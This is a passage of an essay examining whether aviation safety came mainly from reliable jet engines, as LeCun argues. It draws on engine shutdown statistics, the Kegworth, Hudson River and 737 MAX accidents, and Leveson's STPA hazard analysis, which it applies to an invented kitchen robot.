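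The scheme also bears on LeCun's claim that demand paid for reliability. Before ETOPS, the FAA considered 0.02 the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve. Rates then fell to 0.01 or lower, which the FAA credits to design improvements and aggressive maintenance aimed at keeping fleets under the limit. The agency was judging its own programme, and better materials might have lowered the rate anyway. But its explanation makes commercial sense, because airlines wanted to fly twin-engine aircraft across the Atlantic and needed a low shutdown rate to do so. Demand did pay for reliability, but partly because a regulator required it for a profitable route.

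### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose that engines stop once per 100,000 hours and that a flight lasts 17 hours. The chance that a given engine stops is

p = 17 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00017, or 1.7 in 10,000.

If the two engines stop independently, the chance that both do is p², or about 3 in 100 million. This overstates the risk, because after the first shutdown the crew will head for the nearest suitable airport instead of completing the 17-hour flight. If that airport is at most three hours away, the second engine has to stop within three hours of the first, and the chance of both stopping falls to 2 × 0.00017 × 0.00003, or about 1 in 100 million. The rules tie the permitted distance from an airport to the shutdown rate because the chance of a second failure depends on both.

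All of this assumes independence. Suppose instead that 1% of shutdowns have a cause that stops both engines. The figure is invented, but it is small. The chance of losing both engines is now roughly

p² + 0.01 × p = 0.00000003 + 0.0000017, or about 1.7 in a million.

This is about sixty times the chance for independent engines, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes. Past a certain point, making each engine more reliable barely reduces the risk of losing both. If engineers made the engines ten times less likely to stop through faults of their own but left the shared causes alone, the chance would fall only from 1.73 to 1.70 in a million.

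A single cause sometimes affects every engine on an aircraft. The 1972 records list a DC-10 on which foreign objects damaged the fans of all three engines on the same day. The FAA cites two twin-engine aircraft that ran out of fuel and had to land without power, one in 1983 after ground staff loaded too little and one in 2001 after a leak that the crew had not noticed. It called both landings extremely lucky. Even a working engine stops without fuel, and a spare engine would have drawn on the same supply.

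Regulators deal with such causes by changing things other than the engine. The 2007 rule requires a low-fuel warning while enough fuel remains to reach a diversion airport. It also restricts work on the same critical system of both engines during one maintenance visit, since a mechanic might make the same mistake on both. An airline whose shutdown rate rises too high has to investigate whether a common cause is responsible.

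The FAA also applied parts of the rule to aircraft with three or four engines. Their manufacturers and operators objected that 35 years of safe flying showed this was unnecessary. The agency replied that airliners also divert because of fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure. A Boeing study had examined a modern four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour route. If it lost cabin pressure between about 7 and 12 hours into the flight, it would have to descend to 10,000 feet, and would not have enough fuel at that altitude to reach its destination or return to its starting point. Unless another airport was within reach, everyone aboard could die even though all four engines still worked.

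### Leveson's account of aviation safety

Leveson agrees with LeCun that commercial aviation became remarkably safe, and that learning from accidents helped. The method, which Leveson (2003) calls "fly-fix-fly" in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, is to operate the aircraft, find out why it crashed, and change the design. She thinks it works well for airliners because their basic designs change extremely slowly, so a lesson from one crash still applies to the next aircraft. She also credits tight regulation. When manufacturers introduced computerised flight controls and screen-based cockpits, she writes, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of errors.

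Leveson's 2020 paper is more positive about new technology. She says that major innovations such as the jet engine and computerised control brought new hazards but removed others, and on balance usually reduced accidents. The two accounts can both be true if accident rates rise when a technology is new and later fall below the old level, as the JT9D's record also suggests. She gives no figures in either paper to settle this.

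The later paper also gives fly-fix-fly a much smaller role. Leveson says it was common very early in aviation, before engineers understood aerodynamics, and is no longer the main approach except for very new concepts. Even then, engineers experiment with wind tunnels, test rigs and test pilots, without putting the public at risk. Airliner manufacturers now analyse a design for possible failures before it flies, and build in backups and safety margins so that one failure does not cause a crash. Leveson thinks basing aviation safety on accident investigations would be as grossly irresponsible as not investigating accidents at all.

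She attributes only a small part of the low accident rate to aircraft design. She gives much of the credit to regulators, who audit nearly every aspect of airline operations, and to pilots' associations and other independent bodies. Programmes in which crews report near misses have been enormously successful, she says, because they provide information before anyone dies. She doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed, which would be hard because better aircraft and better oversight arrived together. But if she is even roughly right, LeCun's account leaves out much of what made flying safe.

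### The human cost

Military flying killed thousands of people, in addition to the thousands of passenger deaths that TIME's editors noted. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft in accidents between 1952 and 1966, according to figures that Leveson takes from the safety engineer Willie Hammer. The accidents killed 8,547 people, including 3,822 pilots, or about eleven people a week for fifteen years. Neither the passenger nor the military death toll separates engine failures from other causes, so they show how many people died while flying was becoming safer, but not how many died because of unreliable engines.

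Deaths on this scale did not automatically lead to better designs. Investigators blamed most of the Air Force accidents on the pilots, which gave designers nothing to correct. Many engineers in the industry disagreed with the investigators, arguing that manufacturers had to design aircraft for safety just as they did for performance. The Department of Defense later concluded that fixing designs after each accident cost too much and, for nuclear weapons, was unacceptable. From the 1960s it required its contractors to look for hazards before the first accident.

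## Three airliner accidents that separate engine reliability from safety

Shutdown rates measure how much jet engines improved, but not how much that improvement contributed to the safety of flying, which is the subject of premise 2 of the turbojet argument. Accident investigators can help with this question because they trace the steps from the first fault to the loss and ask what would have interrupted them. In three well-known cases, the condition of the engines did not decide the outcome. At Kegworth, one engine broke and the crew shut down the good one by mistake. On the Hudson River, everyone survived even though both engines had lost power. The two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed even though their engines were working.

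### Kegworth, 1989

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 left London Heathrow for Belfast with 118 passengers and eight crew. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) gives the findings of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). As the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet, the outer part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The airflow through that engine collapsed several times, which shook the aircraft, while the right engine ran normally. The left engine's blade tips rubbed against the lining of its casing, and the air conditioning carried the burning smell to the cockpit.

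The commander took the controls and asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. "It's the le... it's the right one," the first officer answered, and the commander told him to throttle it back about 19 seconds after the vibration began. The shuddering stopped within two seconds of the right throttle closing.

The pilots took this as proof that they had found the fault, but it was a coincidence. Before closing the throttle, they had disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically. The autothrottle had just set the damaged left engine to slightly lower power, and at that setting the engine could run steadily. The smoke cleared too. About two minutes after the first vibration, the crew shut down the right engine.

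The cockpit instruments showed which engine was damaged. The left engine's vibration indicator reached its maximum within about two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot remembered seeing it. This aircraft had a new display that replaced mechanical pointers with small lights, and the vibration pointer sat close to a brighter set of digits in the same colour. The AAIB surveyed 120 pilots, over 90% of those in Britain who had used the display. Most thought it showed engine readings clearly, but 64% of British Midland's pilots and 39% of the others thought it did not draw attention to rapid changes. The survey took place after the crash, which may have influenced the answers, especially at British Midland.

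The display worked, and Trimble blames the wrong diagnosis on haste. He also thinks a warning light on the indicator would probably have prevented the mistake. American and British regulators had approved the display without thoroughly testing how well it informed ordinary airline pilots.

The commander also had reason to overlook the indicator, since he believed such gauges gave false readings and rarely checked them. Older gauges had done so, and airlines had removed them from several types of aircraft. The gauge on the 737-400 was much more reliable, but nobody had pointed this out in his training. The improvement did no good because he still distrusted the gauge.

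British Midland had given both pilots a one-day course on the differences between the 737-400 and the earlier 737-300. The airline had no simulator with the new display, so pilots were likely to see abnormal readings on it for the first time in an aircraft with a failing engine. The commander had flown the new variant for 23 hours and the first officer for 53. The checklists had a procedure for vibration and another for smoke, but none for both together. Almost every engine problem in simulator training ended with an engine shutdown, and the pilots shut down an engine as they had practised.

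Many passengers and three cabin attendants at the back saw flames or sparks from the left engine. The commander then announced that the right engine had given trouble and that he had shut it down. Some passengers were puzzled, but nobody told the pilots. Trimble suggests that passengers assume a pilot knows the state of the aircraft or has made a slip of the tongue. The attendants said they had not heard the word "right", and airlines did not train cabin crew to pass on such observations. Trimble writes that the accident could have been prevented if any of the three attendants had spoken up.

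The commander began to review what had happened about seven minutes after the first vibration, but a radio message interrupted him and he never resumed. On the final approach he tried to increase the left engine's power. When the aircraft was at 900 feet and 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, the engine lost thrust, probably because the broken piece of blade had lodged in the casing and then shook loose into the fan. The first officer tried to restart the right engine, but there was too little time. The aircraft struck a field and then the embankment of the M1 motorway, about 900 metres short of the runway. Forty-seven passengers died, and 74 of the 79 survivors had serious injuries.

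The display and the right engine met their specifications. The left engine did not, because regulators required engines to be free of damaging vibration. Its maker, CFM International, had looked for such vibration on the ground, expecting any that existed to appear there at least faintly, but it occurred only at high climbing power above 10,000 feet. The AAIB later examined two blades that broke in the same way on other 737-400s and found that their dimensions and material matched the manufacturer's drawings. The problem was how the blades and the disk that held them vibrated together.

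A more reliable engine would have prevented this accident, so Kegworth partly supports LeCun. But the broken blade did not by itself put the passengers in danger of a crash, because the aircraft could fly on one engine. The danger arose when the crew shut down the good engine and relied on the damaged one for the landing.

The two later blade failures come close to a controlled comparison. They happened within three days of each other in June 1989, on a Dan Air aircraft and a British Midland one. Each crew felt severe vibration, checked the instruments, correctly identified the damaged engine and landed safely. The Dan Air commander relied entirely on the vibration indicator, because the other readings for the two engines looked alike to him. The comparison is imperfect because the AAIB had been urging the regulator since February to warn pilots about these symptoms, and because the Dan Air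 engine soon lost power by itself, which made the fault harder to miss. Still, the same part broke on all three flights, and people died only on the one where the crew misidentified the damaged engine.

### US Airways 1549, 2009

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard took off from New York's LaGuardia airport. About two minutes later, at 2,818 feet, it flew into a flock of Canada geese. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), each engine took in at least two geese of about eight pounds each. One goose in each engine reached the core, where the fuel burns. It broke small vanes at the entrance to the compressor, and the fragments wrecked the parts behind them. Neither engine could then produce enough thrust to keep the aircraft in the air.

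The engines had met the bird rules in force when regulators approved them, as well as a stricter rule that did not yet apply, but the geese weighed far more than the birds those rules covered. In the strict sense, the engines had not been unreliable. Lowering their ordinary shutdown rate would have made no difference, since a single flock disabled both at once. Engines built to survive bigger birds would have helped, and a defender of LeCun could fairly say that engineers raise such requirements after accidents. But someone has to decide what an engine must withstand before anyone can build one that reliably withstands it.

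The aircraft came down about three and a half minutes after the birds struck. Within ten seconds of the strike, the captain switched on the engine ignition and started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity when the main engines cannot. He then took over the controls while the first officer worked through the checklist for losing both engines. The checklist's first aim was to relight the engines, which had never stopped burning fuel. Because nothing in the cockpit showed how badly the engine cores were damaged, the crew spent 30 to 40 seconds on relight attempts that could not have worked. The NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose the damage under such pressure, and noted that manufacturers could program engine sensors to do it.

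The air traffic controller missed the word "mayday" because another pilot was transmitting at the same moment, but he heard the rest of the call. In under three minutes he offered the captain three runways at LaGuardia and one at Teterboro in New Jersey, and pointed out Newark. The captain turned down the first runway within a minute of the strike and warned that he might end up in the Hudson. None of the offers led to a landing, but they let him rule out the airports early and use his remaining height to line up with the river. The controller could not have warned him about the geese because he had set his radar to hide unidentified echoes, which might be birds, boats or rain. The NTSB agreed that showing them would have made the screen unusable.

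When it ditched, the A320 hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate its designers had assumed when they showed that it could land on water. The rear fuselage gave way and water came in, making the rear rafts unusable. According to the NTSB's finding on the cause, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the FAA had approved the design for ditching without checking whether pilots could achieve the assumed descent without engine power. The airframe met its specification, but simulations after the accident suggested that the average pilot could not achieve that descent.

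Everyone survived, five of them with serious injuries. The NTSB credited the crew and "a series of fortuitous circumstances". Visibility was good, the river was calm, and nearby boats could pick people up from the wings and rafts. The aircraft carried rafts for long flights over water, although this route did not require them. *Survival on the Hudson* (Rosenkrans, 2010), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, treats the well-known photographs of passengers standing on the wings as evidence of danger as well as rescue, because many of them had no life vests. SKYbrary's *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009* counts 35 safety recommendations from the investigation, mostly about ditching, birds and losing both engines at low altitude.

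The hazard here, an airliner at low height without thrust, began outside the aircraft, when its path crossed that of the geese. Nobody died, thanks to people and equipment that had nothing to do with engine reliability, and to a good deal of luck. By contrast, the Kegworth aircraft had lost far less of its thrust when its crew began making mistakes.

The two accidents also share a difficulty that better engines do not remove. The NTSB cites a NASA review of voluntary reports from flight crews. Crews handled over 86% of emergencies well when a good checklist existed, but only about 7% of the others. Crews choose which events to report, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is very large. Engineers remove the common failures first, so the failures that remain are more likely to have no checklist.

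### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX 8, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. The engines worked on both flights.

The engines did, however, play a part in the accidents. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a version of the A320 with more fuel-efficient engines. The MAX's new engines also burned less fuel, partly because they had larger fans. The 737 sits low on the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher on the wing. In that position the engine casings produced extra lift when the nose was high, which made it too easy for pilots to raise the nose further, towards a stall (the point at which the wings lose much of their lift). Regulators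 require the control column to become steadily harder to pull back as an aircraft approaches a stall.

Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so as to push the nose down. MCAS worked only when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. When that sensor gave a false high reading, this happened:

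1. MCAS turned the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, and the nose went down.
2. The pilots pulled back on the control column and used a switch on it to turn the stabiliser back.
3. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again, because the reading was still high.
4. The cycle went on until the pilots cut the power to the stabiliser's motor or lost control.

On the Lion Air flight the sensor was off by about 21 degrees because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The pilots countered the software more than twenty times before they lost control. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. As with the fan blades in 1989, the same fault led to different outcomes depending on what the crew did.

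Boeing responded to the first crash by reminding pilots of the procedure for cutting electrical power to the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the procedure then required them to turn the stabiliser by hand, and the aircraft was flying too fast for that. The engines were running perfectly, but they were still near take-off thrust, which added to the speed and made the aircraft harder to recover. When the crew restored the electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

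In an early design, MCAS moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and needed a second kind of reading, of the forces on the aircraft, before it acted. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second condition so that MCAS would also work at low speed, which left the system dependent on one sensor. Some of the FAA officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not know about the change, and the agency had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds, but its simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off at the same time.

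In *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's successful use on a military tanker, the KC-46, was evidence enough, but the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. The tanker's version compared two sensors, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column. Boeing's reasoning resembles that behind the reuse of Ariane 4's guidance unit on Ariane 5.

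Boeing had a commercial reason to keep pilots uninformed, because airlines wanted to save on training by buying an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, without time in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. It asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing had also intended the cockpit to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. British Midland's pilots had a day's course on a display they had never seen fail, while the Lion Air pilots did not know that the system working against them existed.

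More reliable engines would not have prevented the Lion Air crash. The engines and the MCAS software met their specifications, but the sensor did not. A more reliable sensor would have prevented the crash as it happened, so a reliability engineer could reasonably count this as a component failure. But sensors of this type sometimes fail, through damage as well as bad calibration, and the hazard was a design in which one false reading could make MCAS repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots did not know why. Boeing eventually changed the design so that MCAS compares both sensors, acts once for each genuine event and cannot overpower the control column.

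The MAX also bears on LeCun's claim that a better turbojet is also a safer one. The new engines were better by the measure airlines cared about most, fuel efficiency. But fitting them changed how the aircraft flew, and the software added to compensate was the source of the danger. The same hazard could have arisen with flawless engines, because they would still have been mounted on a wing designed for smaller ones.

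### How much reliable engines contributed

These cases were chosen because engine reliability did not match the outcome, so they do not show how often that happens. A defender of premise 2 can fairly say that such accidents stand out today because engineers have prevented so many others. Once engines rarely fail, most remaining accidents must have other causes, however many lives the better engines have saved. A tally of recent crashes would therefore understate how much engine improvements have contributed to safety.

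The share of accidents caused by engine failure is hard to estimate because accidents rarely have one cause. Kegworth could count as an engine failure, since a broken blade started it, or as a pilot error, since Trimble gives the shutdown of the wrong engine as part of the cause. A small sample in his report gives a rough estimate. The AAIB compared Kegworth with 13 accidents to similar-sized jets in the United States and Canada between 1972 and 1988. Two of them, or 15%, were forced landings without power. The true share could be higher, because an engine failure may also have begun some of the five take-off accidents in the sample, or lower, because aircraft also lose power when they run out of fuel. The AAIB chose crashes that at least some people could survive, to study seats and cabins, so the figure can't be generalized to all accidents.

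The shutdown rates allow a different estimate. Take a twin-engine jet on a three-hour flight, and suppose that it needs an hour to reach an airport after one engine stops. At the 1960s rate of about 40 shutdowns per 100,000 hours, the chance that one engine stops and the other follows within the hour is

2 × 3 × 0.0004 × 0.0004 = 0.00000096, or about one in a million.

At one shutdown per 100,000 hours, it is

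2 × 3 × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000006, or less than one in a billion.

If airlines made ten million such flights a year, the old rate would produce about ten double shutdowns a year and the new one about one every 170 years. The calculation leaves out causes that stop both engines at once, such as the geese over New York, so the real improvement is smaller, though still very large. No amount of pilot training or air traffic control could have made up for engines that stopped as often as those of the 1960s.

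Airlines also used part of the gain in engine reliability to cut fuel and maintenance costs by crossing oceans on two engines. A four-engine aircraft with modern engines would be even less likely to lose all its thrust through independent failures, but regulators and airlines judged two engines safe enough.

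## Safety as control of a whole system

In the Kegworth, Hudson and 737 MAX accidents, the outcome depended on how engines, instruments, software, crews, training and regulators worked together. Leveson thinks this is typical of accidents. She developed a model of how accidents happen, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and used it as the basis for STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a procedure for finding hazards in a design.

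Both start from the idea of an emergent property, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be determined from any part alone. Weight is not emergent, since an engineer can weigh the pieces of an aircraft separately and add up the figures. According to the handbook by Leveson and John Thomas, this kind of addition works only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, and if the parts do not affect one another through feedback or other indirect routes. Safety does not meet those conditions. An engineer can test a valve on a bench and estimate how often it will open on command, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

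The handbook gives an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so the devices worked as their makers intended and disabled them. The cars then blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

### Constraints, controllers and feedback

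If safety comes from interactions, designers achieve it by limiting those interactions with safety constraints. In Leveson's model, an accident happens when nothing enforces such a constraint effectively. At the Bhopal chemical plant in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the constraint was that methyl isocyanate must never touch water. Leveson asks why none of the controls around the chemical worked, including refrigeration units, gauges, a scrubber for escaping gas, a flare tower and safety audits, instead of stopping at the broken part or careless worker that investigators will find there if they look for one. The essay *System safety*, which summarises her account, lists gauges out of service, weak responses to earlier audits, and cost-cutting that had reduced maintenance and staff. She concluded that a series of small decisions had moved the plant to a point where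 any slight error could cause a major accident.

She uses the word "control" broadly, to include physical design such as a high-power outlet behind a door that breaks the circuit when anyone opens it. She calls this a passive control because no one has to notice anything or act. An active version would need a sensor to detect the open door, a computer to respond and a switch to cut the power, and each of these adds ways for the system to fail. Engineers often use active controls anyway because they are lighter, more flexible or able to work over long distances. She also counts maintenance routines, laws, insurance and people's own self-interest as controls.

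An active controller, such as a thermostat or an airline manager, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The goal is to enforce the safety constraints. The model, which Leveson calls a process model, represents the current state of the process and how it will respond to an action. A thermostat's model may include little more than the room temperature and the setting. Pilots and managers use mental models.

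Many accidents begin when a controller's model no longer matches the process. In the Three Mile Island accident, operators commanded a valve to move and saw an indication that it had, but the indicator showed only the electrical power to the valve, which had not moved. The Mars lander's software recorded the craft as landed while it was still about 40 metres up. At Kegworth, the pilots believed the wrong engine was damaged.

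Controllers are usually controlled themselves. Leveson's hierarchy for a regulated American industry such as air transport runs from the legislature down to regulators, courts, insurers and unions, then to company management, the managers of particular projects or operations, the human operator, the automatic controller, and finally the machine. Laws, standards, budgets and procedures pass down, and test results, audits and accident reports pass up. She draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, and links them because a manufacturer has to tell operators what its safety analysis assumed. Boeing broke such a link when it left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual.

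Government does not have to be part of this hierarchy. Leveson would prefer that company managers take responsibility, since they control the design directly, and that government step in if they will not.

Delays matter at every level. A town's water utility can check quickly for leftover chlorine, a rough sign of contamination, or wait for more accurate laboratory samples. Standards can take years to change while the technology keeps changing. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters' newer, jam-resistant radios could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. Managers' models can be wrong too. The wrong constant that put the Milstar satellite in a useless orbit got through partly because each group thought another was testing the software with the actual flight data, and nobody was.

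### A kitchen robot, step by step

STPA has four steps. The analyst identifies the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out how each could happen. In an invented example, a household robot cuts vegetables with a kitchen knife and plans its movements with a world model, as in LeCun's objective-driven AI.

In the first step, the people with a stake in the robot choose the losses. Say they choose injury to a person and damage to the home. Two hazards could lead to injury:

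- H1: the robot moves its blade closer to a person than a set minimum distance;
- H2: the robot leaves a knife where a child can reach it.

A failed camera does not belong on this list, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint. The robot must keep its moving blade beyond the minimum distance, and it must not leave a knife within a child's reach. A further constraint applies if the first is violated. The robot must detect that someone is too close and stop the blade before it touches them.

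The minimum distance depends on how long the robot takes to detect a hand and stop the blade. If that takes 0.3 seconds and a reaching hand moves at 1.5 metres per second, the hand covers 45 centimetres before the blade stops. The minimum distance must therefore be at least 45 centimetres, plus however far the blade travels in that time. At that distance, anyone preparing food beside the robot would keep stopping it.

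The second step is the control structure, with the arm and knife at the bottom as the process under control and three controllers above them.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | What its model must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Instructions and warnings to the owner; software and guardrails for the planner | Injury reports, complaints, robot logs | How people use the robot, and in what kitchens |
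| Owner | Starting and stopping tasks, setting limits | Watching the robot, reading its display | What the robot can and cannot detect |
| Planner | Commands to the arm to cut, stop, grip and release | Cameras, force and position sensors | Where the blade, the food and the people are |

The planner's process model is its world model. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) use a similar model for software that changes its own behaviour. They treat its planning module as a controller and its store of knowledge as a process model, which may be inaccurate.

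In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action could lead to a hazard. An action can do so in four ways, and the table gives an example of each. The analyst has to state the circumstances in every entry, because designers would never include a command that was always dangerous.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The planner does not command a stop while someone's hand is moving towards the board | H1 |
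| Given when harmful | The owner starts the cutting task while a child is standing at the board | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The manufacturer warns owners that the robot misses gloved hands only months after the first injury report | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner stops commanding the grip before the knife is in its block | H2 |

A designer might object that, in the second example, the planner would notice the child and refuse to cut. The handbook keeps such entries anyway because STPA is a worst-case method, and a safeguard may fail when it is needed.

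In the fourth step the analyst asks how each unsafe action could happen, and how a safe command could be carried out improperly. The planner might not command a stop because its world model classifies an orange rubber glove as a carrot, or because steam from a pan hides the hand from the cameras. The owner might have put the board beside a doorway, so that people are already too close when they first come into view. Or the planner might command a stop, but the arm takes longer to halt than its designers allowed because the owner has fitted a heavier knife. No part has failed in any of these cases, though the analyst would also list failures such as a dead camera or a jammed joint.

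The analyst then writes constraints to prevent these cases, and each one needs a person or a part to carry it out.

| Unsafe action | Constraints on the machine | Constraints on people |
|---|---|---|
| No stop for a hand | Treat any unidentified object near the board as a hand; stop when the view is blocked | The manufacturer must say how much clear space the board needs; the owner must provide it and fit only approved knives |
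| Start with a child present | Refuse to start when anyone is within the minimum distance | The owner must check for children before starting |
| Late warning | Log every contact and emergency stop | The manufacturer must review injury reports within a fixed number of days and warn owners |
| Grip released early | Hold the knife until a sensor in the block detects it | The owner must keep the block out of children's reach |

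Designers can move some of these duties from people to the machine. If the robot cut vegetables only inside a closed box whose door cut the power to the blade, the owner would have less to check, but the robot would be less useful. The essay on system safety describes a similar choice for radioactive solutions, which become dangerous when too much comes together. A plant can train its staff to keep the containers apart, or use containers that staff cannot bring close together. Other duties are harder to move, because a robot in one kitchen has no record of injuries in other homes and no way to detect in advance that a toddler is coming to stay at the weekend.

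Duties that stay with people also create requirements for the machine. If the owner has to step in when steam blocks the cameras, the robot must signal that its view is blocked. The handbook derives feedback from responsibilities in the same way for aircraft brakes. The crew must switch off a faulty brake computer, so the aircraft has to show them when the computer is faulty. Even with good feedback, an owner drawn as a controller may not do what the instructions require. Some owners won't check for children, so the analyst has to go through the steps again with that in mind.

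### Comparisons with older methods

Analysts most often use two older methods. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested both against STPA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for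 the software.

| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest, and both differences were statistically significant. Students using it listed nearly twice as many requirements as those using fault trees and worked about a third longer, so they listed more per hour. They also came close to the two-hour limit and might have found more with extra time.

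The evidence for STPA is weaker than the table suggests. Each group merged its work into one list, so each method's score comes from three lists. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests they measure how much each group wrote down, not how much of a known set of dangers it found, and a long list can contain trivial items. The researchers also sorted requirements into types partly with a scheme from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured her method. They acknowledge that the participants were students with little experience of safety analysis.

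Leveson makes much stronger claims. The handbook says that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. Her slides, *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, refer to hundreds of evaluations and say that those measuring cost found STPA cheaper by orders of magnitude. The Stuttgart students found it slower. Both could be true if fault trees for a large industrial system take far longer than a two-hour student exercise, but the slides give no data to check this.

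Leveson's best example is a test for EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry. Expert teams each used one of the older methods to analyse the same nuclear plant safety system, while two students spent two weeks analysing it with STPA. The organisers then revealed that a plant with this design had already had a serious event. By Leveson's account, only the STPA analysis had found the scenario behind it. This is a better test than counting requirements because the analysts did not know the answer beforehand, but it is one case, and Leveson created STPA.

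She also describes navy escort vessels that ran into each other twice during trials. Her group found dangerous scenarios that the standard analysis had missed, but the people responsible did not act on them, saying that their own method had worked for 40 years. Within two months of entering service, one of the vessels hit a submarine in a scenario her group had found. It is unclear from this account how many of the other scenarios ever happened.

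### Criticisms

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in accident analysis based in Germany, set out several objections in *Component Reliability and System Safety* (2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He recalls a 2003 comparison in which analysts applied an early version of STAMP to a German railway derailment. The railway passed instructions down its hierarchy, often without the feedback that STAMP requires, and the method counted each missing feedback loop as a cause. Ladkin points out that the railway could have replied that it had run this way for 150 years with few such accidents. He concluded that STAMP had a particular idea of a well-run organisation built into it.

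A long record of few accidents does not prove that the feedback was unnecessary. But Ladkin is right that a missing loop is not a cause just because the analyst expected to find one. The analyst also has to ask whether the derailment would still have happened with the loop in place. Ladkin's own method, Why-Because Analysis, includes such a test. He says the test could be added to STAMP, but that Leveson was never receptive to the idea. The newer handbook is less rigid than the version he describes, since it allows a control action without matching feedback.

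Ladkin also says that two decisions largely determine the result of any analysis: how much detail to include and when to stop looking. This applies to STPA too. The handbook says that its four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the particular cases, such as the rubber glove in the kitchen analysis. Diemert and Weber warn that analysts who apply STPA blindly may do an inadequate job, and they supply a template for their type of software. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way of writing scenarios, intended partly to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. This should reduce the differences between analysts, though skill will still matter. An earlier tutorial, *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024), says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become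 proficient.

Ladkin's objection about components is the most relevant to the turbojet argument. He writes that civil air transport became so safe by pursuing component reliability rigorously, as regulations still require. The fall in engine shutdown rates largely supports him. Leveson replies that STAMP includes component failures and treats backup parts, safety margins and maintenance as controls. This answers the charge that she ignores reliability, but her method may still give it too little weight, because an analyst with limited time who studies interactions has less time to study the parts.

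Suppose the robot's brake fails to stop the blade once in 10,000 attempts, and the robot makes 20 emergency stops a day. At 7,300 stops a year, the brake in a single kitchen would fail about twice every three years on average. STPA yields the constraint that the blade must stop, but it does not set an acceptable failure rate for the brake. The FAA needed figures of that kind to write its rules on long twin-engine flights.

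Leveson leaves out probabilities deliberately. In her slides, she writes that the aim is to design and operate a safe system, "not to predict the likelihood of a loss". She argues that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do, and that new technology has no record to estimate from. She cites the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. The manufacturer's models predicted that a cell would overheat and vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery fault also shut down the unit powering the smoke-removal system, so the crew could not direct the smoke out of the aircraft. A bad estimate like this can give false comfort. But a manufacturer with a limited budget still has to decide whether to address gloves or brakes first, and ranking the losses by severity does not settle the choice when both lead to the same injury.

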